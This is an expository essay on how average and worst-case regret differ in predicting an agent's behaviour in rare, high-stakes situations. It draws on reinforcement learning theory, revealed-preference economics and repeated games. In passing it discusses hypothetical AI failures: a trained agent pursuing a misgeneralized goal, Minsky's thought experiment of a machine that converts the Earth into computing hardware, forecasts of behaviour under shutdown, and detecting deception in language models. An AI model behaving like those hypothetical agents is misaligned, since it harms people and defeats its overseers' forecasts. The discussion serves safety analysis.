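# Average-case and worst-case suboptimality in predicting what an agent does in rare, high-stakes situations

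## Average regret, worst-case regret and predicting an agent from its goal

In goal-based prediction, a forecaster attributes a goal to an agent, works out which action would best serve that goal in the agent's situation, and expects the agent to take it. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the agent works inside, but the method depends on the agent being good at pursuing its goal, and real agents always fall somewhat short.

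Two common measures of the shortfall are average regret and worst-case regret. Average regret is how much the agent loses, compared with the best it could have done, averaged over many situations. Worst-case regret is the most it loses in any one of them. An evaluator can estimate the average from a modest sample, but the worst case is far harder to establish, and the two can differ by any factor. The average is an especially poor guide to situations that are rare or that an adversary has picked. The forecasts that matter most for AI safety, such as what a system does when its operators try to shut it down, are about situations of this kind.

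### Predicting from goals and predicting from mechanisms

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained goal-based prediction with a chess-playing computer. An opponent who knew the whole program could predict its next move by following its instructions step by step, which Dennett called taking the design stance. In principle, someone could also trace the electrical currents through the machine, which is the physical stance. Both stances are mechanism-based because they predict an action from how the system computes it. But the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way. An opponent did better to take the intentional stance, which meant working out the best move given the rules and aims of chess and expecting the program to play it.

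He thought such forecasts "very precarious". They assume that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal, so a flaw in the design will make the forecast wrong without warning. The forecaster may also misjudge the machine's goals or the information it has, or may be worse than the machine at finding good moves. Some positions also have no single best move to predict.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described a similar method for firms. Someone who knows only that a firm maximises profit can often predict how its prices will respond to a sales tax, without knowing who in the firm makes the decisions. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) also explained that this method stops working when a system meets its goal only approximately, because its internal properties then "show through" in its behaviour. A bridge behaves as a level surface under ordinary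 traffic, and only overloading reveals the materials it is made of. An electric motor reverses on command until the task requires a quicker reversal than the motor can manage. On this view, goal-based prediction fails first under strain, and a long record of good performance in easy conditions gives little warning of the failure. Measuring how closely a system meets its goal requires some definitions.

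### Definitions

A state is the situation in which the agent chooses, including any input or prompt. A policy π is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state; π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. The value of a policy is what the agent can expect to gain, by its own goal, from a state onwards:

V(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps when the agent starts in s and follows π, E stands for the expected value, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write V∗(s) for the highest value that any policy attains from s, and Q∗(s, a) for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. The action gap measures how much worse one action is than the best one in the same state:

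gap(s, a) = V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)

The best action has a gap of zero and every other action has a gap of zero or more. Regret applies the same comparison to the whole policy:

regret(π, s) = V∗(s) − V(π, s)

If the agent makes only one decision, its regret in a state is the average gap of the actions it takes there, weighted by how often it takes each one.

Average regret is Σ w(s) · regret(π, s), where the weight w(s) is the share of the test, or of real use, that state s makes up. Most measurements of real systems yield an average of this kind. Worst-case regret is the maximum of regret(π, s) over some set of states. The set must be specified, because "never loses more than 0.01" is a different claim for the positions in a test file than for all legal positions on a board. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, the standard definition of a near-optimal policy uses the worst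 case over all states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the traditional definition of an ε-optimal policy as one with V∗(s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε in every state s.

### Three policies with the same average

Suppose three policies each make single, separate decisions. Policy A always picks an action 0.001 worse than the best one. Policy B picks the best action except in one decision per 1,000, where it loses 1. Policy C picks the best action except in one decision per 10,000, where it loses 10. All three have an average regret of 0.001.

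| Policy | Average regret | Worst-case regret over these states | Share of decisions where it departs from the best action | Highest average if states may become up to 1,000 times as common | The same, up to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01% | 1 | 10 |

A short test would misleadingly rank A last, although it is the only one of the three policies whose losses are no cause for worry. In a test of 500 randomly drawn decisions, C has about a 95% chance of showing no loss and B about a 61% chance, while A loses a little on every decision. A forecaster who always predicts the best action would also rate C highest, because that prediction is right for C 9,999 times in 10,000 and wrong for A every time.

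Now suppose conditions change and C's bad states come up in one decision in ten instead of one in 10,000. They have become 1,000 times as common, and 1,000 is their reweighting factor. C still does the same thing in each state, but its average regret is now 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is 1,000 times what it was. Policy A's average regret would not have changed. In general, if no state becomes more than k times as common, the new average is at most k times the old one, since each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most k. The new average also can't exceed the worst-case regret. If a state that never came up in the test can now occur, k is infinite and the old average places no limit on the new one.

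The same arithmetic shows how large the worst-case regret can be for a given average. A state's weight times its regret cannot exceed the average, so if the rarest state has weight β, the worst-case regret is at most the average divided by β. If we treat C's bad decisions as one state with weight 0.0001, this limit is 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10, which equals C's regret in that state.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, proved a version of this relation for a harder problem, in which the agent cannot tell some states apart. Their agent is a controller that steers a language model towards assisting with a request, asking for clarification or refusing. It sees only a few features of the model's internal activity, so a whole group of states may look alike to it, and it must make one choice (or use one set of odds) for all of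 them. Let κ be the lowest average regret that any shared choice achieves over the group, and Γ the lowest maximum regret that any shared choice achieves. With β again the weight of the rarest state in the group,

βΓ ≤ κ ≤ Γ

The left half holds because even the choice with the lowest average regret has a regret of at least Γ in its worst state, and that state has a weight of at least β. The right half holds because an average never exceeds a maximum. The theorem is about the best available choice, so it can't be used to evaluate a particular controller that somebody has already built.

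One of Li and Shen's examples has three states. Asking for clarification is a mistake only in the third, refusing only in the first and assisting only in the second, and each mistake has a regret of 1. If the third state has a weight of 0.0001 and the other two split the rest, always asking has an average regret of 0.0001. No shared choice does better, so κ is 0.0001. But always asking has a regret of 1 whenever the third state comes up. Choosing among the three responses at random with equal odds reduces the maximum regret to 1/3, the lowest possible value, so Γ is 1/3. A designer who looks only at the average would therefore pick the rule that always fails in the rare state. Li and Shen also show that Γ equals the largest κ over all possible weightings of the group. How much the worst case matters depends on who or what sets the weights once the system is in use.

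### What a small regret rules out

Regret is a quantity of value, and a forecast is about actions. A short argument connects them. Suppose that an agent making single decisions has average regret ε, and pick some gap Δ that would count as a serious mistake. Gaps are never negative, so the decisions with a gap of at least Δ contribute at least Δ times their own frequency to the average. Hence

P(gap ≥ Δ) ≤ ε/Δ

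This is Markov's inequality. If the average regret is 0.001, at most one decision in 1,000 can have a regret of 1 or more, and at most one in 10,000 can have a regret of 10 or more. Policies B and C reach these limits exactly, so the average alone can't give a tighter bound.

The probability here is over all decisions, so the bound is weaker for the rare, high-stakes states where a safety forecaster would like to use it. If those states make up a share p of all decisions, the chance of a serious mistake within them may be as high as ε/(Δp), which reaches 1 when p falls to ε/Δ. With the numbers for policy C, the bound is consistent with a perfect record elsewhere and certain failure in the one high-stakes state in 10,000.

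A worst-case bound avoids this problem. If regret is at most ε in every state of a stated set, the same argument applies to each state separately, so in each one the agent takes actions with a gap of at least Δ with probability at most ε/Δ, however rare the state is. An agent that does not randomise therefore never takes an action with a gap above ε in these states. An agent that randomises may still take an action with a gap of 100ε, but at most one time in a hundred. The bound allows either agent to take any action with a gap of ε or less every time.

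*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an exact equation for regret when an agent chooses between two actions. If the actions succeed with probabilities u and v, and regret is measured as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, then regret equals the probability of choosing the worse action times |u − v| / max(u, v). An agent whose regret is at most 0.05 therefore picks the worse action at most 5.6% of the time when the two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time. If they succeed 51% and 49% of the time, the agent could pick the worse one every time, because its regret would be only 0.039.

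So a tolerance ε is informative only relative to the differences in value between actions in the state a forecaster cares about. Turner proves the limiting case: if rewards lie between b and c, and value is the discounted average reward per step, then every policy is ε-optimal once ε reaches c − b. Even a small tolerance can allow large deviations from the best choice, because where an objective is smooth and flat near its peak, the allowed deviation grows with the square root of the tolerated loss.

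### Why unvisited states carry no weight

Most agents of interest make many decisions in a row, and each decision affects which states come next. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity that handles this, now known as the performance difference lemma. For any two policies π and π′ and a starting state s₀,

V(π, s₀) − V(π′, s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A′(s, a) ]

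where A′(s, a), the advantage, is how much an agent gains by taking action a once in state s and then following π′, compared with following π′ from the outset. The expectation is over the states and actions that come up under π. More exactly, it uses the visit distribution of π, which gives each state the weight

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at step t)

Let π′ be an optimal policy. The advantage is then the action gap with a minus sign, and the lemma becomes a formula for regret:

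regret(π, s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · gap(s, a)

The proof takes one step and repeats it, as Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, does line by line for the general case. From s₀ the agent takes an action and lands in some next state s₁. Its total loss is the gap of that action plus γ times whatever it goes on to lose from s₁:

regret(π, s₀) = E[ gap(s₀, a₀) ] + γ · E[ regret(π, s₁) ]

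Applying the same equation to s₁, then to s₂, and so on leaves the sum of all the gaps, each discounted according to when it occurs, which is the formula above.

The regret from s₁ onwards is never negative, so an agent whose regret in a state is at most ε also has an expected gap of at most ε for its next action there. The bound for single decisions within each state therefore also applies to long sequences of decisions.

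The other consequence is that an agent can have zero regret from the start and still be far from optimal in a later state, if it never reaches that state. The weights d(s) come from the agent's own behaviour, so such a state has a weight of zero. Suppose an agent always goes through the left of two doors, which is optimal, but would press a button that loses it 10 if it went through the right one. Its regret from the start is zero, but if somebody locks the left door, it loses 10. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, note that in tasks with a fixed number of steps, a policy can earn the highest possible return while choosing bad actions in states that it never visits.

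Training can create such blind spots as well as leave them in place. Kakade and Langford describe a learning agent with two states that at first spends 20% of its time in one of them. As it learns to do better in the other state, it stays there more, and the share of its time spent in the first falls as low as one part in ten million. Average reward then stays nearly flat for a long time, because improvements in the first state barely change the average, even though the agent may need them to do well overall. Kakade and Langford propose starting the agent in a wide spread of states during training, and they bound its shortfall. If the best one-step improvements still available average less than ε over the states the agent visits, its total shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and how often the agent does. That ratio is a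 reweighting factor like the one that turned C's 0.001 into 1.

### Small regret, wrong forecast

A forecaster who has measured a small regret and then sees the agent do something else has three quite different explanations to choose from.

Perhaps the forecaster had the goal right, but the state was rare in the test or absent from it, so the agent's large loss by that goal had little or no weight in the average. More testing in that kind of state would have exposed the problem, as would a worst-case bound over a set that included it. Policy C and Simon's bridge are both examples of this.

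Alternatively, the agent may be nearly indifferent between several actions. Policy A makes every forecast of its exact action wrong but loses almost nothing by doing so. More testing or a worst-case bound is of little use here, because the agent already satisfies the bound. The forecaster can instead predict only that the agent will choose some action whose gap is below its tolerance. If those actions differ in ways that people care about, only knowledge of the mechanism (habits, defaults, the order in which a program considers its options) will narrow the forecast further.

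The remaining explanation is that the agent was pursuing a different goal all along. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese usually require the same moves. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of the training mazes, and the score in each maze runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in the others, so its average regret under the cheese goal is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, it accepts this mouse. Now suppose that after training the cheese is elsewhere in a share β of the mazes, and that heading for the corner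 can lose at least C in each of those. The paper proves that some policy that passed training will then have an average regret of more than βC. That policy will still navigate competently, unlike an agent that is merely lost.

The same paper also analyses a worst-case measure, where training instead minimises the largest expected regret over all the mazes in a stated set. If training comes within ε of the minimum, the resulting policy loses at most ε under any mixture of those mazes, which rules out the corner-seeking mouse. The proof assumes that the reward is correct even in the odd mazes and that the policy can observe which maze it is in. In experiments on small grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find a policy with this guarantee. The guarantee covers only regret measured from the start of each maze, so what the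 mouse would do in a corridor it never enters still does not count.

A language model's goal is especially hard to identify. With an animal, an observer can assume hunger or fear and infer from its movements what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that observers can't safely make such assumptions about language models, because researchers dispute which drives they have, if any. On this account, an observer watching a model act is often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour. Low regret under one candidate goal is then weak evidence that the goal is the right one, since other candidates may score as well on the same test.

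### Loss to the agent and harm to people

Regret measures loss by the agent's own goal, so it need not track harm to people. A chess program that blunders away its queen has a large regret but hurts nobody. Turner retells a thought experiment by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which a machine set to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware. The machine has zero regret because it did what best served its goal, and predicting its behavior from that goal would correctly forecast the catastrophe.

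An agent's indifference between actions is dangerous for the same reason. In a smaller example of Turner's, a robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because its designers never thought to penalise that. The paths that kick and avoid the card may be equally good by the robot's goal, with a gap of zero, so even a perfect worst-case bound doesn't determine which one it takes, although the card's owner cares. Forecasting harm therefore requires both the agent's goal, to predict the action, and a second scale, in human terms, to decide which states and near-ties to examine closely.

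Averaging also assumes that gains in one place can offset losses in another. One loss of 10 affects policy C's average as much as 10,000 losses of 0.001. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, objects that some errors can't be offset, since a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving more safely afterwards. Plaut studies an agent that can act or abstain when a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. In this setting, any learning rule that always acts in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret in the worst case. Plaut's algorithm abstains on inputs too unlike those it knows, and tries to learn only where it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic.

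## Consumers and firms: small losses, large differences in what is chosen

Economists commonly assume that consumers maximise utility and firms maximise profit. In the 1980s they usually tested these assumptions statistically. A researcher chose a formula for a consumer's utility, worked out what exact maximisation implied about the numbers in it (such as that two of them must sum to one) and estimated those numbers from data. If the estimates differed from the implied values by more than chance would explain, the researcher rejected the theory.

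Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that exact optimisation was never a plausible hypothesis, and that for most purposes it is enough if people and firms nearly optimise. Given enough data, a significance test will reject optimisation even for an agent whose shortfall is trivial, and the test statistic gives little indication of the shortfall's size. Varian proposed measuring the shortfall in money. For a firm, this means calculating how much more profit it would have made at one period's prices with the inputs and outputs it chose in another period. The result, as a percentage of profit, is a kind of regret, although it leaves out any better plan that the firm never tried. It can also overstate the firm's error. If the better plans mostly date from later years, Varian notes, the firm may not have had the technology for them at the time.

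Varian considered it reasonable to list these percentages period by period, or to report their average or the largest. The choice may not matter much for deciding whether a firm is "more-or-less" an optimiser, for which he suggested a 5% cut-off. It matters more for forecasting one particular decision, as his data on consumers show.

### Revealed preference and the Afriat index

Utility has no market price, so to measure a consumer's waste, economists first infer what the consumer prefers from what they could have bought and didn't. This method is called revealed preference. Suppose a shopper spends 100 tokens a week on apples and bread.

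| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought for 100 tokens | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A: 30 apples, 35 loaves | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | B: 40 apples, 20 loaves | 95 |

In week 1 the shopper bought A when B was cheaper, which suggests a preference for A. In week 2 the shopper bought B when A was cheaper. No ranking fits both choices if the shopper always likes having more. With more baskets, contradictions can form longer loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out loops of any length. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of choices satisfies GARP, all of them maximize a single well-behaved utility function.

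GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly a shopper's choices fail it. For a given fraction e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence of preference only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. When e is 1, both comparisons in the table count. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the rejected basket cost almost as much as the chosen one. Just below 0.95, the week 2 comparison drops out because A would have cost 95 of the 100 tokens, and this removes the contradiction. The index is therefore 0.95, which means the shopper's choices are consistent with wasting up to 5% of the budget.

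Even with an index this high, an observer may be able to predict very little. Suppose the observer has seen only week 1, and in a third week both goods cost 1 token and the shopper has 65 tokens, exactly enough to buy A again. A perfect optimiser who spends all 65 would buy at least 35 loaves, since any basket with fewer would have cost less than A in week 1, when the shopper chose A. If the shopper may waste 5%, every way of spending the 65 tokens passes the test. With 70 tokens, the observer can predict that this shopper will buy at least 25 loaves, compared with at least 30 for a perfect optimiser. The tolerance therefore eliminates forecasts that depend on close comparisons and weakens the others.

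A second paper, *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990), applied these ideas to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and clothes. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of groups of goods, so that relative prices varied by a factor of four. Twenty-nine patients never contradicted themselves. Afriat's index gives one number per person, so Varian also estimated how far each week's budget would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. Of the 266 weekly choices (his text mistakenly gives 256), 252 needed no adjustment and only five were less than 95% efficient.

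Varian concluded that the patients came very close to optimising, which is a fair description of the group. The waste in his results averages about 0.25% over all 266 choices. But one patient's choice in week 5 was only 81% efficient, a waste more than 70 times the average. Even 81% is a generous estimate, because the procedure is designed to remove each contradiction with the smallest possible adjustment. A simpler index, which lowers the score of every choice involved in a contradiction, gives the same patient 59% in another week.

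### Far from the forecast, close to the optimum

One of Varian's figures shows a consumer whose basket is far from the predicted one, even though an equally good basket would have cost only slightly less. Suppose the observer knows that a shopper's utility is the number of apples times the number of loaves. Apples and loaves cost 1 token each and the budget is 100 tokens, so the best basket has 50 of each. If the shopper buys 60 apples and 40 loaves, the forecast of 50 each is off by 20%. About 49 of each would have given the same utility for 98 tokens, so the shopper wastes only 2% of the budget. Buying 51 apples and 49 loaves is a tenth as large a deviation and wastes a hundredth as much, 0.02%.

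This is an instance of the square-root relation mentioned in the previous section. The slope of the payoff is zero at any smooth peak, so the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. For a deviation d,

loss ≈ kd²/2

where k measures how sharply the payoff curves at its peak. An agent that loses at most ε may therefore deviate by up to

√(2ε/k)

The shopper's k is 0.04, so a tolerated loss of 2 tokens permits a deviation of √(4/0.04) = 10 apples. Cutting the tolerated loss a hundredfold cuts the permitted deviation only tenfold. The ε/Δ bound in the previous section limits how often an agent makes mistakes with large losses, whereas this rule describes how much its choices can still vary when the losses are small.

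A small average loss can also favour the wrong forecast. Varian fitted a Cobb-Douglas utility formula to American spending on durable goods, nondurable goods and services from 1947 to 1987. The formula implies that consumers always spend the same share of their budget on each category. When he set those shares to their historical averages, the implied waste averaged 2% and was below 1% in most years. A regression on the quantities bought gave different shares and an average waste of about 5%.

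By that standard the first estimate is clearly better. But Americans were spending a growing share of their money on services, so its errors were largest at the two ends of the period. Its implied waste was 7.4% in 1947 and nearly zero in the mid-1960s, then rose every year from 1979 to reach 6.4% in 1987. The regression's implied waste was 19% in 1947 but only 0.6% in 1987, so someone forecasting 1988 would probably have done better with the regression, despite its worse average.

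### Near-rational consumers

Economists call behaviour near-rational when it departs from the optimum but the agent loses little by it. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made the idea prominent in 1985, when they asked whether small departures from rationality could make a large difference to whole economies. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption to Near-Rational Alternatives*, applied it to the permanent income theory, in which people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. In this theory, a person who learns of a future pay rise should start spending more right away. Cochrane calculated that a consumer who ignored such news and simply spent each quarter's income would typically lose between 10 cents and $1 a quarter, or less.

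Economists had been rejecting the theory because people got this timing wrong, but by Cochrane's figures, people had little to gain under the theory from getting it right. Cochrane proposed treating the range of choices with trivial losses as "economic standard errors", a margin around each prediction within which the theory predicts little. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* similarly criticizes approximate equilibrium in games for making too many predictions.

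Cochrane's calculation was for an average consumer, whose spending is as smooth as the national total. Caballero (1992), in *Near-Rationality, Heterogeneity and Aggregate Consumption*, pointed out that individuals' circumstances vary much more, so they could lose more from the same neglect. In his model, each person leaves their spending alone until it has drifted a set distance from the ideal, then resets it. Using American data for 1953 to 1989, the estimated distance is about 17% in either direction. The estimated loss is still only 0.26% of consumption a year, multiplied by a standard measure of the person's risk aversion. The individuals in the model are therefore near-rational too, even though their spending is often well away from the ideal.

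Some predictions follow from Caballero's rule but not from the goal alone. After a long boom, many people are close to the point of raising their spending and few are close to the point of cutting it. Total consumption should then respond more to good news than to bad, while after a slump it should respond more to bad news. Caballero found small asymmetries of this kind in the data. Predicting them is mechanism-based because an observer has to know something about how people adjust.

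### Bounds on how people respond to prices

Chetty (2009), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, used the square-root rule to work out how much an observed response reveals about people's preferences. The price elasticity of demand, η, is roughly the percentage by which people cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If they lose at most a fraction ε of what they would optimally spend on a good, their demand can differ from the optimum by a proportion of about

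√(2ηε)

With an elasticity of 1 and a loss of 1%, the permitted deviation is 14% in either direction. The curvature k is now 1/η, because people who respond strongly to prices are also nearly indifferent between neighbouring quantities, which makes their purchases harder to predict. Patients who need a fixed dose of an essential medicine have an elasticity close to zero, so their permitted deviation is also close to zero.

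In a draft from March 2009, Chetty limited the loss of every individual. The later version limits only the average loss across people, so the 14% applies to average demand, and individuals can deviate further. When a few people make all the errors, average demand is easier to predict, but what those people choose is harder to predict. For example, if a quarter of people account for all the loss, each of them can lose 4% and be 28% away from the optimum, while average demand is off by at most 7%.

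Yes-or-no choices are more predictable. If people either buy a good or don't, and nobody tolerates a loss above 1% of its price, only people who value the good within 1% of its price can decide wrongly. With an elasticity of 1 again, Chetty calculates that the number of buyers stays within about 1% of the optimum. The payoff has no flat peak here, because someone who values the good at 10% above its price loses the whole 10% by not buying it.

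This argument requires the 1% limit to apply to each person's loss. If it applied only to the average loss among people who ought to buy, everyone who values the good at up to 14% above its price could fail to buy it. They would make up about 14% of the people who ought to buy and lose about 7% on average, so the average loss across the whole group would be about 1%.

Economists usually estimate an elasticity from how people respond to a price change. If people can be some way off the optimum both before and after the change, the observed response may be far from the one their preferences imply. Chetty shows that with a 1% tolerance and a 20% price change, an observed elasticity of 0.2 is compatible with a true elasticity as high as 2.3. A 40% price change lowers that upper bound to 0.85. With a tolerance of ε, people may not respond at all as long as someone who started at the optimum would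 lose no more than 4ε by ignoring the change. This is because the same choice can be at one edge of the permitted range before the change and at the opposite edge after it. The optimum can therefore move twice as far as the distance from the optimum to the edge, and doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

Taxes on earnings fit this pattern well. For everyone except top earners, ignoring the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 and working the same hours would have cost less than 2% of a year's income, and studies found that only top earners responded in the short run. Ignoring a tax change when deciding whether to work at all often costs 5% to 10% of income, and studies consistently find that taxes affect employment. Assuming near-optimality was a poor guide to how many hours most people would work, but it helped predict who would respond and in which decisions.

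Chetty also reconciled fifteen differing estimates with a single elasticity of 0.33 by allowing losses of 0.5% of after-tax earnings. The method requires an assumption about how much loss people tolerate, and Chetty offers 1% as a plausible benchmark. It also assumes that the model of what people want is correct. Applying the result to a new and much larger reform requires assuming that people's tolerance for loss stays small when the stakes are high, which an average over past reforms can't establish.

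### Comparing slopes instead of money

A different measure, from de Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, stays closer to the choice itself. At an optimum with some of each good in the basket, the rate at which a consumer is willing to trade one good for another equals the rate at which the market trades them. Economists call this the first-order condition. The shopper with 60 apples and 40 loaves would give up only 40/60, or about 0.67, of a loaf for another apple, while the market charges a whole loaf. The index is the smallest ε for which

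1 − ε ≤ (consumer's rate)/(market rate) ≤ 1/(1 − ε)

for every pair of goods in every observed choice. If the goal is unknown, the researcher uses whichever utility function gives the lowest ε. For the shopper's 60 and 40 the index is 33%, although the waste was 2%. For 51 and 49 it is 4%, against a waste of 0.02%.

De Clippel and Rozen prove that the share of money wasted, as measured by Afriat's index, never exceeds the slope index. To see why, let p be the true prices and q the prices at which the chosen basket x would have been exactly optimal. The ratio of p to q for each good lies between some number m and m/(1 − ε). Any basket y that is at least as good as x must cost at least as much at prices q. Hence

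p·y ≥ m(q·y) ≥ m(q·x) ≥ (1 − ε)(p·x)

so the shopper could not have saved more than a fraction ε. The reverse fails because the mismatch in slopes grows in proportion to the deviation, while the loss grows with its square.

For the shopper whose utility is apples times loaves, a limit of 2% on each measure allows very different behaviour:

| What is at most 2% | Apples the shopper may buy in a given week | Which other measures this keeps at or below 2% |
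|---|---|---|
| Waste, averaged over many weeks | Anything from 0 to 100, but the extremes in at most one week in 50 | Neither |
| Waste in the worst week | 40 to 60 | Average waste |
| Mismatch of slopes in the worst week | 49.5 to 50.5 | Average waste and waste in the worst week |

The slope index gives the tightest forecast here, but only because the observer knows the goal and the two goods are poor substitutes. The same index measures how far a consumer would have to misjudge relative prices for their choices to be optimal at the prices they perceive. If the shopper regarded apples and loaves as interchangeable and their prices differed by 1%, misjudging the relative price by 2% could move the whole budget from one to the other.

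De Clippel and Rozen compared the measures on 1,182 adults, each of whom had divided money between two equally likely outcomes under 25 different budgets. The slope index was strictly larger than the share of money wasted for over 75% of the adults, and the two measures ranked the more rational person differently in 15% of all pairs. Neither measure is very informative unless a researcher knows how easily the budgets could have exposed a mistake. Varian's American spending data, for instance, satisfy GARP perfectly, but a violation was unlikely because steady growth meant that the country could nearly always afford the previous year's basket and more. De Clippel and Rozen therefore compared the adults with simulated shoppers choosing at random, and still found a good deal of rationality.

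Both Afriat's index and the slope index score people by their worst choice. De Clippel and Rozen acknowledge that some would call a person who makes occasional gross errors more rational than one who makes frequent moderate errors, and their index would also work with an average. They say researchers have favoured the worst case largely because the alternatives are harder to compute. In this experiment, a person's score reflects the worst of 25 choices and puts no limit on how much they would waste under a 26th budget.

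## Repeated games and learning algorithms: small loss overall, large loss at one moment

The adults in that experiment made 25 separate choices, and the order didn't matter. In a long game, or while an algorithm is learning, observers usually add up losses over time, and a large loss at one moment can barely change the total. Game theorists encountered this problem in repeated games, where the loss comes at a known date, and reinforcement learning researchers encountered it in algorithms that keep experimenting, where the loss comes at an unknown one.

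### Cooperating in the last period

In a prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, analyse a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

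Suppose the players repeat this game 101 times, in periods 0 to 100, and each period of delay multiplies a payoff's value by 0.95. Both follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting ever after. Defecting early against such an opponent is a mistake, because it gains 1 once and gives up 2 in every later period. But period 100 is the last, so a player who still cooperates then gives up 1 and gets nothing in return. Valued in period 0, this loss is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. It grows to 0.08 when valued in period 50, 0.36 in period 80 and 1 in period 100.

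In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategy while the other players keep theirs, and in an ε-equilibrium no player can gain more than ε. The economist Roy Radner used a version of this idea in 1980 to study collusion between firms in a market with a known end date. Radner's version requires each strategy to be within ε of the best one after every possible history of play, but it values the loss as of the start of the game. Mailath and colleagues call this an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium. In their own version, the contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium, the loss counts at its full value when the choice arrives. With γ as the discount factor, the two conditions for a choice in period t are

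ex ante: γᵗ × (loss from period t onwards) ≤ ε

contemporaneous: loss from period t onwards ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 0.01, the ex ante condition allows both players to cooperate in all 101 periods. It also allows them to defect from the beginning, or to cooperate until an agreed period, the 90th or later, and then defect. A forecaster who knows only that the players satisfy this condition can't predict whether they will cooperate at the end.

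Under the contemporaneous condition, the only forecast for players who don't randomise is that they always defect. Cooperating in period 100 lowers a player's payoff by 1, which is more than any ε below 1, so both players defect then regardless of what happened before. Nothing they do in period 99 can therefore affect period 100, so cooperating in period 99 also lowers a player's payoff by 1, without any later gain. The same argument applies to each earlier period, back to period 0.

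Radner also defined an alternative test that measures the loss at the moment of choice but averages it over the remaining periods, without discounting. Cooperation then passes if enough periods remain. With a tolerance of 0.01, it fails in the last 99 periods.

| How the loss counts, with a limit of 0.01 | Longest cooperation allowed in 101 periods, without randomising |
|---|---|
| Discounted to the start of play | All 101 periods |
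| Averaged over the remaining periods | The first 2 periods |
| In full, when the choice arrives | None |

Period 100 isn't a rare state, since it arrives in every game. Its weight in the regret formula from the first section is small only because it comes late. If an agent's regret from the start is ε, its regret after a particular history h of length t can be as large as

ε / (γᵗ × P(h))

where P(h) is the probability that its own behaviour leads to that history. For the trigger strategy this is 0.95¹⁰⁰ / 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 1, exactly the loss in the last period. If ε is zero, the limit is zero for every history that can occur. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes this contrast. A policy with the best possible value at the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach, but a policy that is ε-optimal at the start need not be ε-optimal later.

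### Mistakes that a slightly different goal could explain

A forecaster rarely knows an agent's payoffs exactly. If each payoff in the forecaster's model may be wrong by up to ε/2, a comparison between two strategies can be wrong by up to ε. A strategy that is optimal for the real agent may therefore look up to ε worse than the best one in the model, and a forecaster who considers only the model's exact optima would miss it.

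Mailath and colleagues prove that if a set of strategies is exactly optimal after every history in some game with payoffs within ε/2 of the model's, it is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the model. Conversely, every such equilibrium in which players don't randomise is exactly optimal after every history in some game with payoffs that close to the model's.

The ex ante definition lacks this property. Cooperation in period 100 would be optimal only if the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 2 to 2.5 and the reward for defecting alone fell from 3 to 2.5, or if the payoffs changed in some other way by at least as much. An observer who sees the players cooperate in the last period therefore can't attribute it to having slightly misjudged their goals, even though cooperating then lowers their payoff by only 0.006 as valued from the start.

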